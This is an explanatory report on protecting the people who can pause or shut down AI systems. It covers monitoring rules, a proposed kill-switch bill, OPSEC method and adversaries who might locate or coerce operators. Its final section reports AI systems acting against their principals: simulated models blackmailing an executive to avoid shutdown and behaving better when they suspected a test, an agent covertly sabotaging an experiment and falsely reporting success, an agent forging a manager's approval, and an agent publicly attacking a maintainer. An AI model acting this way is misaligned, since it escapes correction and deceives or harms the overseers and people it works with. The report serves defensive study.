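# Operational security for the people who run and shut down dangerous AI systems

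## Who can stop an AI system, and what operational security means

Operational security, or OPSEC, is the practice of finding and controlling the small, often public facts that an adversary could use to work out something that must stay hidden. The US military developed it during the Vietnam War to keep its plans from leaking. It can also protect the operators of powerful AI systems, meaning the people with the authority or access to run, pause or shut down such a system. Some operators, alone or as a group, hold stop authority, the recognised power to pause or shut a system down. Anyone who wants the system to keep running, to stop or to come under someone else's control has a reason to find out who those people are and when they are on duty.

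### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has publicly described how stop authority works during its training runs. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring routine. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.

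If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI monitors evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it extended the monitoring to all tool use.

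Doubt about whether an alarm is real counts in favour of stopping the system. An adversary who wants a run to continue therefore has to get the people on call to declare the alarm false, while one who wants it halted only has to keep them from settling the question in time.

Software has since taken over more of the work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a misconfiguration in September let a model in training reach the live internet; the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing it three minutes later. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that every research job must check with before it can get output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that Control Room cuts off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop,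 that a monitoring system can send that instruction itself, and that all requests fail if Control Room goes down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes OpenAI's stated goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Meeting that goal would relieve some of the pressure on responders who are on call at night. The people who maintain the monitor and decide when a stopped run may restart would still be needed, and they would also be operators.

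### Kinds of operator

On-call responders make fast decisions about single runs, while executives make slower and larger ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, its leadership approves or rejects safety recommendations and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. An executive's role is usually public knowledge, so there is little point in hiding it, but their home address and movements can be kept private. A responder's role can be kept private too.

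Evaluators at government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run powerful models to test them. They can end their own tests, but doing so does not remove the model from its developer's servers.

Data-centre staff have access to the machines and can disconnect them, but they may not have the authority to do so. Axios points out that there is no single plug to pull, because strong AI systems run across many computers. One technician can therefore interrupt part of a system, but probably not all of it.

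Government officials might also order a shutdown. This has apparently happened once in the United States. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to replace this improvised use of export law with an explicit power to order shutdowns.

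### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, would require some AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. These companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill would cover a company if its system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, is offered to third parties, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

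The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of those actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include cases where the system unintentionally kills ten or more people or does $100 million of damage, hides from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or escapes control. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime, and the company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying it.

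The bill contains nothing on protecting the people who would carry out an order. (It does use the word "operator", but for whoever runs or deploys a system, not for an individual with stop authority.) Three of its provisions would affect them all the same:

- Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one, is itself a covered incident. The wording does not limit this to interference by the AI, so it might reach a person who coerces an operator.
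- Nonpublic information that a company submits to the Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That would help if the company had to hand over staff names.
- A company under an order would have to notify affected users as soon as practicable. Outsiders could then learn of a shutdown while the people performing it were still at work.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because covered incidents must occur outside structured testing and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this gap among the open questions. In such cases, the company's own staff would probably keep the authority to stop the system.

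Critics doubt that the power would work even where it applied. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the magazine Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and warned that companies would meet the federal minimum and stop there (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). His first objection is partly about speed, and it has force because an order that needs a formal determination and consultation with two other officials can hardly be as fast as a 30-minute rule. The federal power looks more useful against a company that refuses to stop.

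In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, which looks doubtful. On December 4 the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that some lawmakers supported a "kill switch" requirement, but that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

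### Where operational security came from

By the summer of 1966, American commanders could see that their bombing in Vietnam was doing less damage than they had expected. According to *Purple Dragon* (1993), the National Security Agency's history of what followed, they reasoned that the enemy was probably not breaking the most secure American codes and could not have enough spies to learn of every operation in advance, so perhaps US forces were unintentionally revealing their plans.

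The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised a survey under the cover name Purple Dragon. Its teams studied each operation step by step from the adversary's position, and took small details as seriously as large ones. They found a likely leak in the routine paperwork for the B-52 raids. International aviation agreements required a flight plan and an altitude reservation request for any aircraft passing from one air traffic control area to another. Controllers then broadcast the aircraft's route, altitude and times to neighbouring centres.

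The teams recommended changes. In December 1966, the first month of the survey, North Vietnamese stations sent alerts before 34 percent of the B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. In April 1967 they did so before 5 percent, with less than half an hour's warning. These figures cover only the two stations the NSA had identified and compare only two months, so they can't show how much of the drop came from the survey or whether warnings travelled by other routes. But the drop was large and came straight after the changes.

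The survey teams also left some practices unchanged. They considered changing how refuelling aircraft communicated, but decided against it. The change would have complicated refuelling without shortening the enemy's warning by much, because North Vietnamese radar could detect the fighter-bombers coming.

Two decades later, the Purple Dragon method became government policy. In January 1988 President Ronald Reagan issued *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* (NSDD 298), which required a formal operational security programme in every executive department and agency with classified or sensitive national security work. The directive reduced the method to five steps and left the final choice of measures to the manager responsible for the mission.

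### The five steps, applied to one operator

Ruth is a hypothetical operator at an AI company. She is on call for shutdown alarms one week in four and publishes research under her own name on monitoring AI systems.

1. Identify critical information, the facts that would let an adversary act against the team. For Ruth these are the weeks in which she holds stop authority and the place where she sleeps during them.
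2. Analyse threats: who the adversaries are, what they want and what they can collect. Ruth's team assumes that someone who wants a training run to continue can read her papers, her professional profiles and her public code.
3. Analyse vulnerabilities by looking at the work as an outsider would see it. The team finds that a conference biography mentions her "incident response" duties, and that her public code contributions stop every fourth week.
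4. Assess risk, which means weighing the chance that an adversary will use a weakness, and the harm that would follow, against the cost of fixing it. The team judges that the biography and the gaps together could expose her shifts, and that taking her name off her papers would damage her career for little gain.
5. Apply countermeasures. Ruth drops the line from her biography, the company varies her shifts, and her name stays on the papers.

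The order of the steps is less strict than the numbering suggests. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a guide from the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, which trained US agencies in the method, describes steps that mostly run in parallel and continue in a cycle after the countermeasures are in place. Ruth's new shifts could create a new pattern, so somebody has to check them too. The guide also says that some information can't be protected at an acceptable cost. A manager must then accept the damage or cancel the operation, and cancelling could mean taking Ruth off call.

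An indicator is an observable fact or habit that points to critical information. The line in Ruth's biography and the gap in her code contributions are both indicators. Neither is secret, and neither reveals her shifts by itself.

Linkage means establishing that two records, accounts or traces belong to the same person. Suppose Ruth also complains about night alarms on a forum under a pseudonym. An adversary who connects that account to her second pseudonymous account has linked the two. If the adversary connects either account to her real name, that is deanonymisation.

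Her anonymity set is everyone who fits what the adversary knows about her. Suppose 200 people belong to the teams that answer alarms, and the adversary knows only that tonight's responder is one of them. A random guess is right one time in 200. If the adversary learns that the responder publishes on monitoring, perhaps 15 people remain. If only three of those have gone quiet online this week, a guess is right one time in three, and an adversary willing to approach several people could try all three. Each of these indicators looked harmless when Ruth's team considered it separately.

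The duty roster records which operators hold stop authority and when, so anyone who obtained it would not have to guess. It should therefore be kept in a compartment, which is a set of information and systems open only to named people who need it. Ruth can see her own shifts and the colleague she hands over to, but her co-authors can't see either.

### How it differs from cybersecurity and privacy

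Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from unauthorised access. It would keep an intruder out of Ruth's duty roster, but it would not stop an outsider from reconstructing the roster from her biography and code contributions, because that requires no break-in. The Purple Dragon teams met the same limit in Southeast Asia, where, the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff recount, traditional security programmes were already in place but were not enough. Conversely, a team with no revealing habits still loses its roster if someone steals the file, which is why the White House wanted OPSEC measures to complement computer, personnel and physical security.

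Personal privacy and operational security overlap, most obviously in protecting a home address, but they serve different interests. Privacy protects Ruth, so she can ordinarily waive it, for example by telling people that she is spending the week at her sister's house. If she is on call that week, her location is also critical information, and her colleagues and the people who depend on a working shutdown have a stake in protecting it. Her team can therefore ask her to keep quiet about things she would happily share. This does not give her employer a general claim on her private life, and a team that collects every detail about its operators in order to protect them creates a file that attackers would want to steal.

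### Standards that might apply

The US government has widened its operations security programme since 1988. In January 2021, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-28, extended the duty to all executive departments and agencies, as Federal News Network reported in *Agencies are on the hook to increase ‘operations security’ training, education*. The memorandum is unclassified but not approved for public release, so outsiders can't check its wording. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which runs the programme, explains this restriction in *National Security Council Interagency Policy Committee (IPC) OPSEC Requirements* (2022).

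A US government evaluator or an official who might order a shutdown would fall under that general duty through their agency. A responder at a private AI company would not automatically fall under it, although the programme can extend to "trusted partners". Neither NSDD 298 nor NCSC's public page on the programme, *Operations Security*, mentions AI operators. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI system, but would not require them to cover the safety of the people doing it.

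A standard written for AI operators may still exist, for instance in a company's or agency's internal rules, so a team setting up protection should ask before writing its own. If the team finds none, the general material is a reasonable place to start. NCSC offers a sample critical information list, a checklist for public websites and a self-evaluation form, all of which Ruth's team could adapt.

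## Which people and organisations might target operators

Ruth's team planned against one adversary, someone who wants a training run to continue. A real team has several to consider. Some would want to prevent a stop, some to force one, and some to gain access to an operator's credentials or the model itself. Others would want revenge on the people they blame for AI or on whoever shut down a system they relied on.

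An adversary's aim determines what they must find out first. Someone who wants to prevent a stop needs to know the most, because they have to reach the people on call at the time, which takes the duty roster or something close to it. Someone who wants to force a stop could target the same responders or frighten a well-known executive. Someone who wants access can approach anyone who has it, at any time. Someone who wants revenge needs only a name and an address, and may simply choose the best-known person.

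### What attackers can spend

The research organisation RAND (2024) introduced a scale of five "operational capacities" for attackers in a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Each capacity describes the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five to the theft of research know-how.

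| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders |
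| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

Insiders have far less money than criminal gangs, but RAND groups the two together because insiders start with access. It pairs each level of attacker capacity with a level of security meant to withstand it.

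RAND's OC scale is less useful when the target is a person. RAND built it around theft, which mostly takes technical skill, while arson and threats take none. Someone with a bottle of petrol is at OC1 by budget, but may be more dangerous to an operator's family than a hacking group at OC3.

The other weakness is that each capacity describes a single operation, and a prominent AI company may face many. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If 50 unconnected people each have a 2 percent chance of finding a particular responder's home, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent.

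### Lone attackers

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate alight. Less than an hour later, a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, over both incidents. Its press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to kill anyone inside. Police found him with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene.

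The prosecutors say he was carrying a document headed "Your Last Warning", in which he admitted trying to kill the chief executive and called for the killing of other AI chief executives and their investors. It listed the purported names and addresses of several of them. The prosecutors don't say in their summary where he got the addresses or whether they were correct.

The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home evidently knew where Altman lived and where OpenAI had its offices. It is unclear whether he knew anything about Altman's movements. By the time the accused appeared in state court in May, officials still hadn't said whether Altman had been at home during the attack, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Nothing in the prosecutors' account required much research or money, and the whole operation could have fitted within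 the OC1 limits of a few days and $1,000.

The list includes investors, who can't shut down a model, so Moreno-Gama probably chose people for their prominence in the industry and not for any authority to shut one down. The prosecutors describe no demand to shut down a system and mention no engineers or on-call staff among the names.

The evidence that Moreno-Gama had an anti-AI motive comes from his own writings, which authorities quoted in court filings as warning of "impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in state court, and his public defender disputes that he wanted to hurt anyone. She said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which reported in July that a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. PauseAI,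 a group that campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation (Hoodline, 2026). If a court accepts that he was ill, that would be a reason not to treat him as typical of AI's critics, but it would make little difference to the danger faced by the people whose addresses he was carrying.

Two days later, in the early hours of April 12, someone in a passing car apparently fired a shot near Altman's house. There is little evidence that this was a second attack on him, as some headlines called it. San Francisco police arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old, seized three guns, and booked both people for negligent discharge of a firearm, which suggests carelessness more than a chosen victim. Despite its headline, the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) noted that the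 police press release gave no motive and didn't mention Altman. OpenAI said there was no confirmed connection to Altman, according to Gizchina's *Two Attacks Near Sam Altman's Home in 48 Hours* (2026). A threat assessment shouldn't count the shooting as an attack on an AI executive unless evidence of a motive emerges.

The motive was clearer in a shooting in Indianapolis earlier that month. Someone fired 13 times at the home of a city councilman who had spoken in favour of a data-centre project, and left a note reading "no data centers". *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places the shooting in a wider backlash against AI's physical infrastructure. The attacker seems to have picked the councilman for his part in a particular decision, and in that respect he resembled an operator more than Altman did. Unlike a council member's public positions,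 though, a responder's shifts can be kept private.

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after receiving information that a man once associated with Stop AI, a protest group, had expressed interest in harming its staff. Wired reported in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (2025) that he had been on the company's premises before. It described a threat to employees in general and did not mention a list of individuals. Security staff told people leaving the building to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo. This was sensible, because a badge is enough to identify a target for someone waiting outside who knows no names.

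These cases are mildly reassuring for Ruth, because the attackers targeted famous people, public officials or a whole building, rather than a responder with a low profile. Keeping her role private should work well against someone who has only a few days for research, but it does little to protect her from an attacker who comes to her office.

### Criminal groups

Criminals mostly want money, so they might use an operator's access to steal and sell a model, or threaten to disrupt a valuable system unless they are paid. They would first have to learn who holds usable access, and then where that person lives or whom that person would pay to protect. A group at OC3 has up to $1 million and several months to gather this information.

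There seem to be no published counts of criminals coercing AI staff in this way. The closest comparable group with published figures is people who hold cryptocurrency keys. A key is a secret number that lets its holder transfer funds immediately, with no bank to reverse the payment, so an attacker who coerces the holder may not need to break into any computer. The security firm CertiK verified 72 physical attacks on such people worldwide in 2025, 75 percent more than in 2024. Kidnapping was the most common method, with 25 cases.

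Some of the worst cases happened in France. In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland and his partner from his home. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another Ledger co-founder. Police freed both captives. That May, masked men tried to drag the daughter and grandson of the head of Paymium, a French cryptocurrency exchange, into a van on a Paris street. In both cases the attackers tried to get money out of one person by seizing somebody else. A team that protects only the operators on duty would leave their relatives and colleagues exposed to this kind of attack.

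The counts leave out victims who paid and kept quiet, and nobody knows how many people criminals could identify as holders of large sums, so the counts can't be used to estimate any one person's risk. They do show that attackers will use violence against people whose main connection to the money is that they can move it.

The analogy with stop authority is weaker on motive, because a thief can profit from a stolen key immediately, while nobody profits directly from stopping a training run, which colleagues can usually restart. Preventing a stop is more worrying, because an adversary may need to keep an operator silent for only a few hours, and whatever the model does in that time may be impossible to undo. A criminal group would probably target operators only if a client paid it to.

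A business could hire a gang to target operators. A rival might gain from an interruption, and a customer or investor might lose heavily from one. RAND includes industrial espionage organisations in OC3, but a company with money at stake may not need a gang. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "organisational leverage", in which an adversary makes investments or grants that look innocent and later uses the financial or legal hold they give it to force access. The same hold could let an adversary keep a system running by putting pressure on the board, without knowing which operators are on call.

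### Approaches through people

In May 2025, RAND held a workshop on protecting AI research. Ten experts attended in person and ten more contributed separately. Participants consistently ranked human intelligence, the intelligence services' term for getting what they want through people instead of machines, as the highest-priority threat. The experts also judged social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and leaks by former employees to be feasible even for OC1 attackers, the least capable category.

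The panel had only twenty people, and they considered how an adversary might steal ideas, which can leak in a few minutes of conversation. Their judgement probably also applies to the duty roster, because the names of the people on call are even easier to pass on than a training method. It applies less surely to coercion, because an adversary who wants a shutdown has to get someone to carry it out. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report gave very varied estimates of how feasible human-intelligence attacks were, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

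The methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe fall roughly into those that help an adversary find an operator and those that put pressure on one already found. In elicitation, which belongs to the first group, the adversary steers a friendly conversation at a conference dinner or in an online forum towards what they want to know, without the target realising. AI researchers are easy to draw out because their profession rewards open discussion. Ruth might never discuss a shutdown with a stranger but still complain to a sympathetic one that she can't travel next week.

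Former employees already know details that an attacker would otherwise have to find out. They may share them out of ideology, to help a new career, or without realising it. Someone who recently left an operations team knows who was on the rota, how the handover works and which colleague sleeps through alarms. Revoking that person's accounts doesn't remove this knowledge, but changing the rota makes some of it out of date.

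A capable adversary can also plant someone by training its own agent to be a strong applicant for a sensitive job. RAND describes this as costly but highly effective. An agent who joined Ruth's team would see part of the roster legitimately and would eventually hold stop authority, so the adversary would no longer need to bribe an operator.

Once an adversary knows who the operator is, bribery is the simplest approach. RAND's definition of bribery includes people who cooperate as a favour or because they have their own agenda. It cites two American spies, Robert Hanssen, who spied for money, and Ana Montes, who was recruited through her political views. Conviction may matter more than money among AI staff, many of whom hold strong opinions about whether powerful systems should exist. Without being paid, an operator might dismiss a real alarm because they think a pause would hand the lead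 to a worse company, or vouch for a false one because they think the whole project is reckless.

In extortion, the adversary threatens physical, legal or financial harm, sometimes to the target's family. Adversaries often create the leverage themselves by persuading someone to break a small rule, then telling them it was a serious offence and threatening to report it unless they cooperate. This works best when the target is more afraid of the employer than of the blackmailer. A company can make it harder by letting operators admit mistakes early instead of punishing every minor lapse harshly.

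Seduction is slow, but intelligence services have used romantic relationships to gain continuing access to people with secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the small social world of frontier AI research creates opportunities for this. A partner who lived with an operator would also learn their working pattern without asking, including when they get up to answer calls at night.

Insiders can also act on their own behalf. A disgruntled employee may want revenge, or may want to force or prevent a shutdown, and can do harm without a budget because they already know much of what an outsider would have to research. Restricting access to the team's roster reduces the number of employees who know this much, but it can't protect the team from someone who has access.

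### Governments

A foreign government might want to steal a model, sabotage a rival's training run, or keep a system running that its own agencies depend on. It could try to learn almost everything about an operator. OC4 operations use hackers, people who recruit informants and people who can enter buildings. They also have legal cover and can intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

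The budgets in the table can be misleading because a state that already has informants, software and intercepted data can reuse them, so the extra cost of looking into one more person may be small. Ruth's team shouldn't assume she is safe just because targeting her isn't worth $10 million.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how patient a state-backed group can be. The attackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post that Binance's tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk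 from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

The job interviews are the most useful detail for someone protecting operators. AI staff often hear from recruiters, and an interviewer can reasonably ask what a candidate does, with whom and at what hours. One odd invitation means little, but several to people on the same rota in the same month would be a good reason to ask questions. The team can only see that pattern if members report approaches.

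The money at stake at Binance was more than six times the largest budget on RAND's scale, so even an OC5 operation would have paid for itself. Attacking operators offers no comparable cash return. A government would need a strategic reason to do it, and it probably wouldn't care enough about most training runs. That could change with a model that one state sees as a military threat or another can't do without.

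An operator's own government poses a different problem. RAND assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and warned that companies would find it much harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Staff would also be harder to protect there, because a domestic agency may be able to demand the duty roster and can question or detain the people on it. Some of this would be lawful. An operator who received an open shutdown order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would need to work out their legal duty, and should not be considered under attack. A secret instruction to leave a dangerous system running would be harder to handle, and keeping a low profile would not help.

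OC3 is probably the most sensible starting point for a team like Ruth's. It covers insiders and organised criminals, both of whom have done comparable things elsewhere, and the measures against them also stop most lone attackers. Above that level, a determined state will probably find out who the responders are, so the better defence is to make sure that coercing one of them achieves little. An AI system might also research or pressure operators, but it is hard to place on a scale that measures attackers by people and money.

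### No public case of an attack on stop authority

No public case appears to show an adversary targeting someone because they could pause or shut down an AI system. Altman could presumably have ordered a pause, but the evidence against Moreno-Gama suggests he was motivated by hatred of AI and the people who build it. The November 2025 threat was against employees regardless of their jobs, and the Indianapolis councilman had supported a building.

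How reassuring this is depends on the adversary. Firebombings and kidnappings usually reach the news, so there would probably be some sign if lone attackers had been targeting on-call staff. But the record is short, because OpenAI described its 30-minute rule only in August 2026, and few outsiders would have known before then that such responders existed.

A lack of public cases is much weaker evidence when the possible attacker is a government. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Bribery and elicitation leave few traces, however much the attacker spends. A person who took money won't report it, and somebody who gave away a shift pattern over dinner may never realise it.

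AI companies don't appear to publish how often strangers approach, threaten or try to recruit their staff, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens more to operators than to their colleagues. Incident reports under the AI Kill Switch Act might supply some of the missing data, but the bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might not see them.

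## When the AI system itself researches or pressures people

An AI system with a computer, an internet connection and a task does not need staff or a budget of its own to target an operator. It may also be able to read a company's messages and write to its staff. An operator who stops the system also stops its task, so a team has to consider whether the system might look into that operator's private life or put pressure on them.

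The evidence so far comes from simulations, an agent that a private individual ran on the open internet, and a government test that also affected people who weren't involved in it.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment (AI agents pursuing their own aims against their instructions) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a company's email and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. Emails in its inbox showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair, and that he planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system with a different goal. The model could send messages without anyone's approval, and the researchers counted how often it used the affair to pressure Kyle to cancel the replacement.

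Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. They had put the shutdown plan and the affair close together in a small inbox and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. In a real inbox, both facts would be buried among thousands of dull messages. The models may also have noticed that they were in a test. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it suggests that good behaviour in a test can be misleading.

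The scenario also doesn't test whether a model can work out who is able to shut it down, which matters to a team protecting operators. Kyle held stop authority over the model, and the researchers had put his name, the time of the shutdown and his affair in the emails, so the model only had to read them. An adversary looking for Ruth would have to discover that she was on call before it could use anything about her private life.

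Fewer models now resort to blackmail in the original scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports of substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its later Claude models. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate of 0 percent, but the rate rose to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested. Some of the improvement therefore depended on the model recognising the test, although 7 percent is still far below the 2025 rates.

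### What the summer 2026 follow-up found

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six developers by writing simulated workplaces, having an AI auditor play the human characters, and reading the transcripts. In those of their four main case studies closest to an operator's situation, the model either worked around the person who had overruled it or recruited someone else. None of the four involves blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

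Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Maya, the project lead, overruled it and restricted where it could post. The model reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, she would notice and probably restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported a successful run. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

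Gemini did not need to pressure Maya because it could change the experiment without her. An agent with broad access may have little reason to pressure an operator. Tighter technical controls would stop the agent from making such changes directly, and its most promising option could then be to pressure the person who can lift the controls.

In this simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to reach people outside the company through a colleague. The company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The model escalated its complaint to the company's leadership, which told it to drop the matter. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its hidden reasoning, it then considered its colleagues and picked Jenny, a junior researcher it judged to be frightened but possibly willing to act. It gave her evidence, kept reminding her what was at stake,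 and drafted the question she eventually posted to researchers at other companies. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

The model's concern was legitimate, and Jenny approached the model several times on her own initiative, so this was far from coercion. But the model chose a colleague for her willingness to act, as a human recruiter would. A model trying to keep running could, in principle, look for the responder most inclined to dismiss an alarm as false. The researchers had no reliable automated way to count this kind of coaching, so they don't report how often it happened.

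Two smaller cases are closer to the problem of stop authority. In one, Gemini read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. Its manager, Priya, gave it broad instructions as she boarded a flight, and it then deployed security changes that nobody had authorised and forged her name as the approver. An agent that can do this only needs the person whose approval it lacks to be out of reach for a while, and doesn't have to find or frighten them.

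In the other case, a board member asked Gemini for material she could use to influence a colleague's vote. The model searched the company's files, found a restricted personnel note about the colleague's relationship with a former subordinate, and drafted a veiled threat based on it. Anyone on Ruth's staff with an AI assistant and access to personnel files could make a similar request, and that may well be a more likely danger than a model acting alone.

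The follow-up can't show how often any of this would happen in real use. The researchers were looking for failures and tailored their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test.

### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, after he had rejected its proposed code. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools for personal use.

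Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from. When he rejected the AI agent's code, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent used the post to accuse Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and complain that he had rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it.

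The agent researched Shambaugh before attacking him. It didn't have to identify him, because he had rejected the code under his own name. Its posts were about 1,000 words each and contained obvious factual errors, and Shambaugh thought it produced them faster than a person could have by hand.

The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the project later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone. But the attack did hurt Shambaugh's reputation with some readers. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. False information about him then spread further when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed fabricated, AI-generated quotations to him. Ars Technica admitted this and withdrew the article.

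The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only response to the complaints that followed was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They left it running for another six days and didn't explain why.

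They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to leak private information. Nothing in it called for attacking anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks. The agent could also edit the file, so it is unclear who wrote which lines.

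Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He cites the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity and the difference between its prose and the operator's as evidence that it acted on its own. But the operator is anonymous, had reasons to play down their own part, and could have stepped in at any time.

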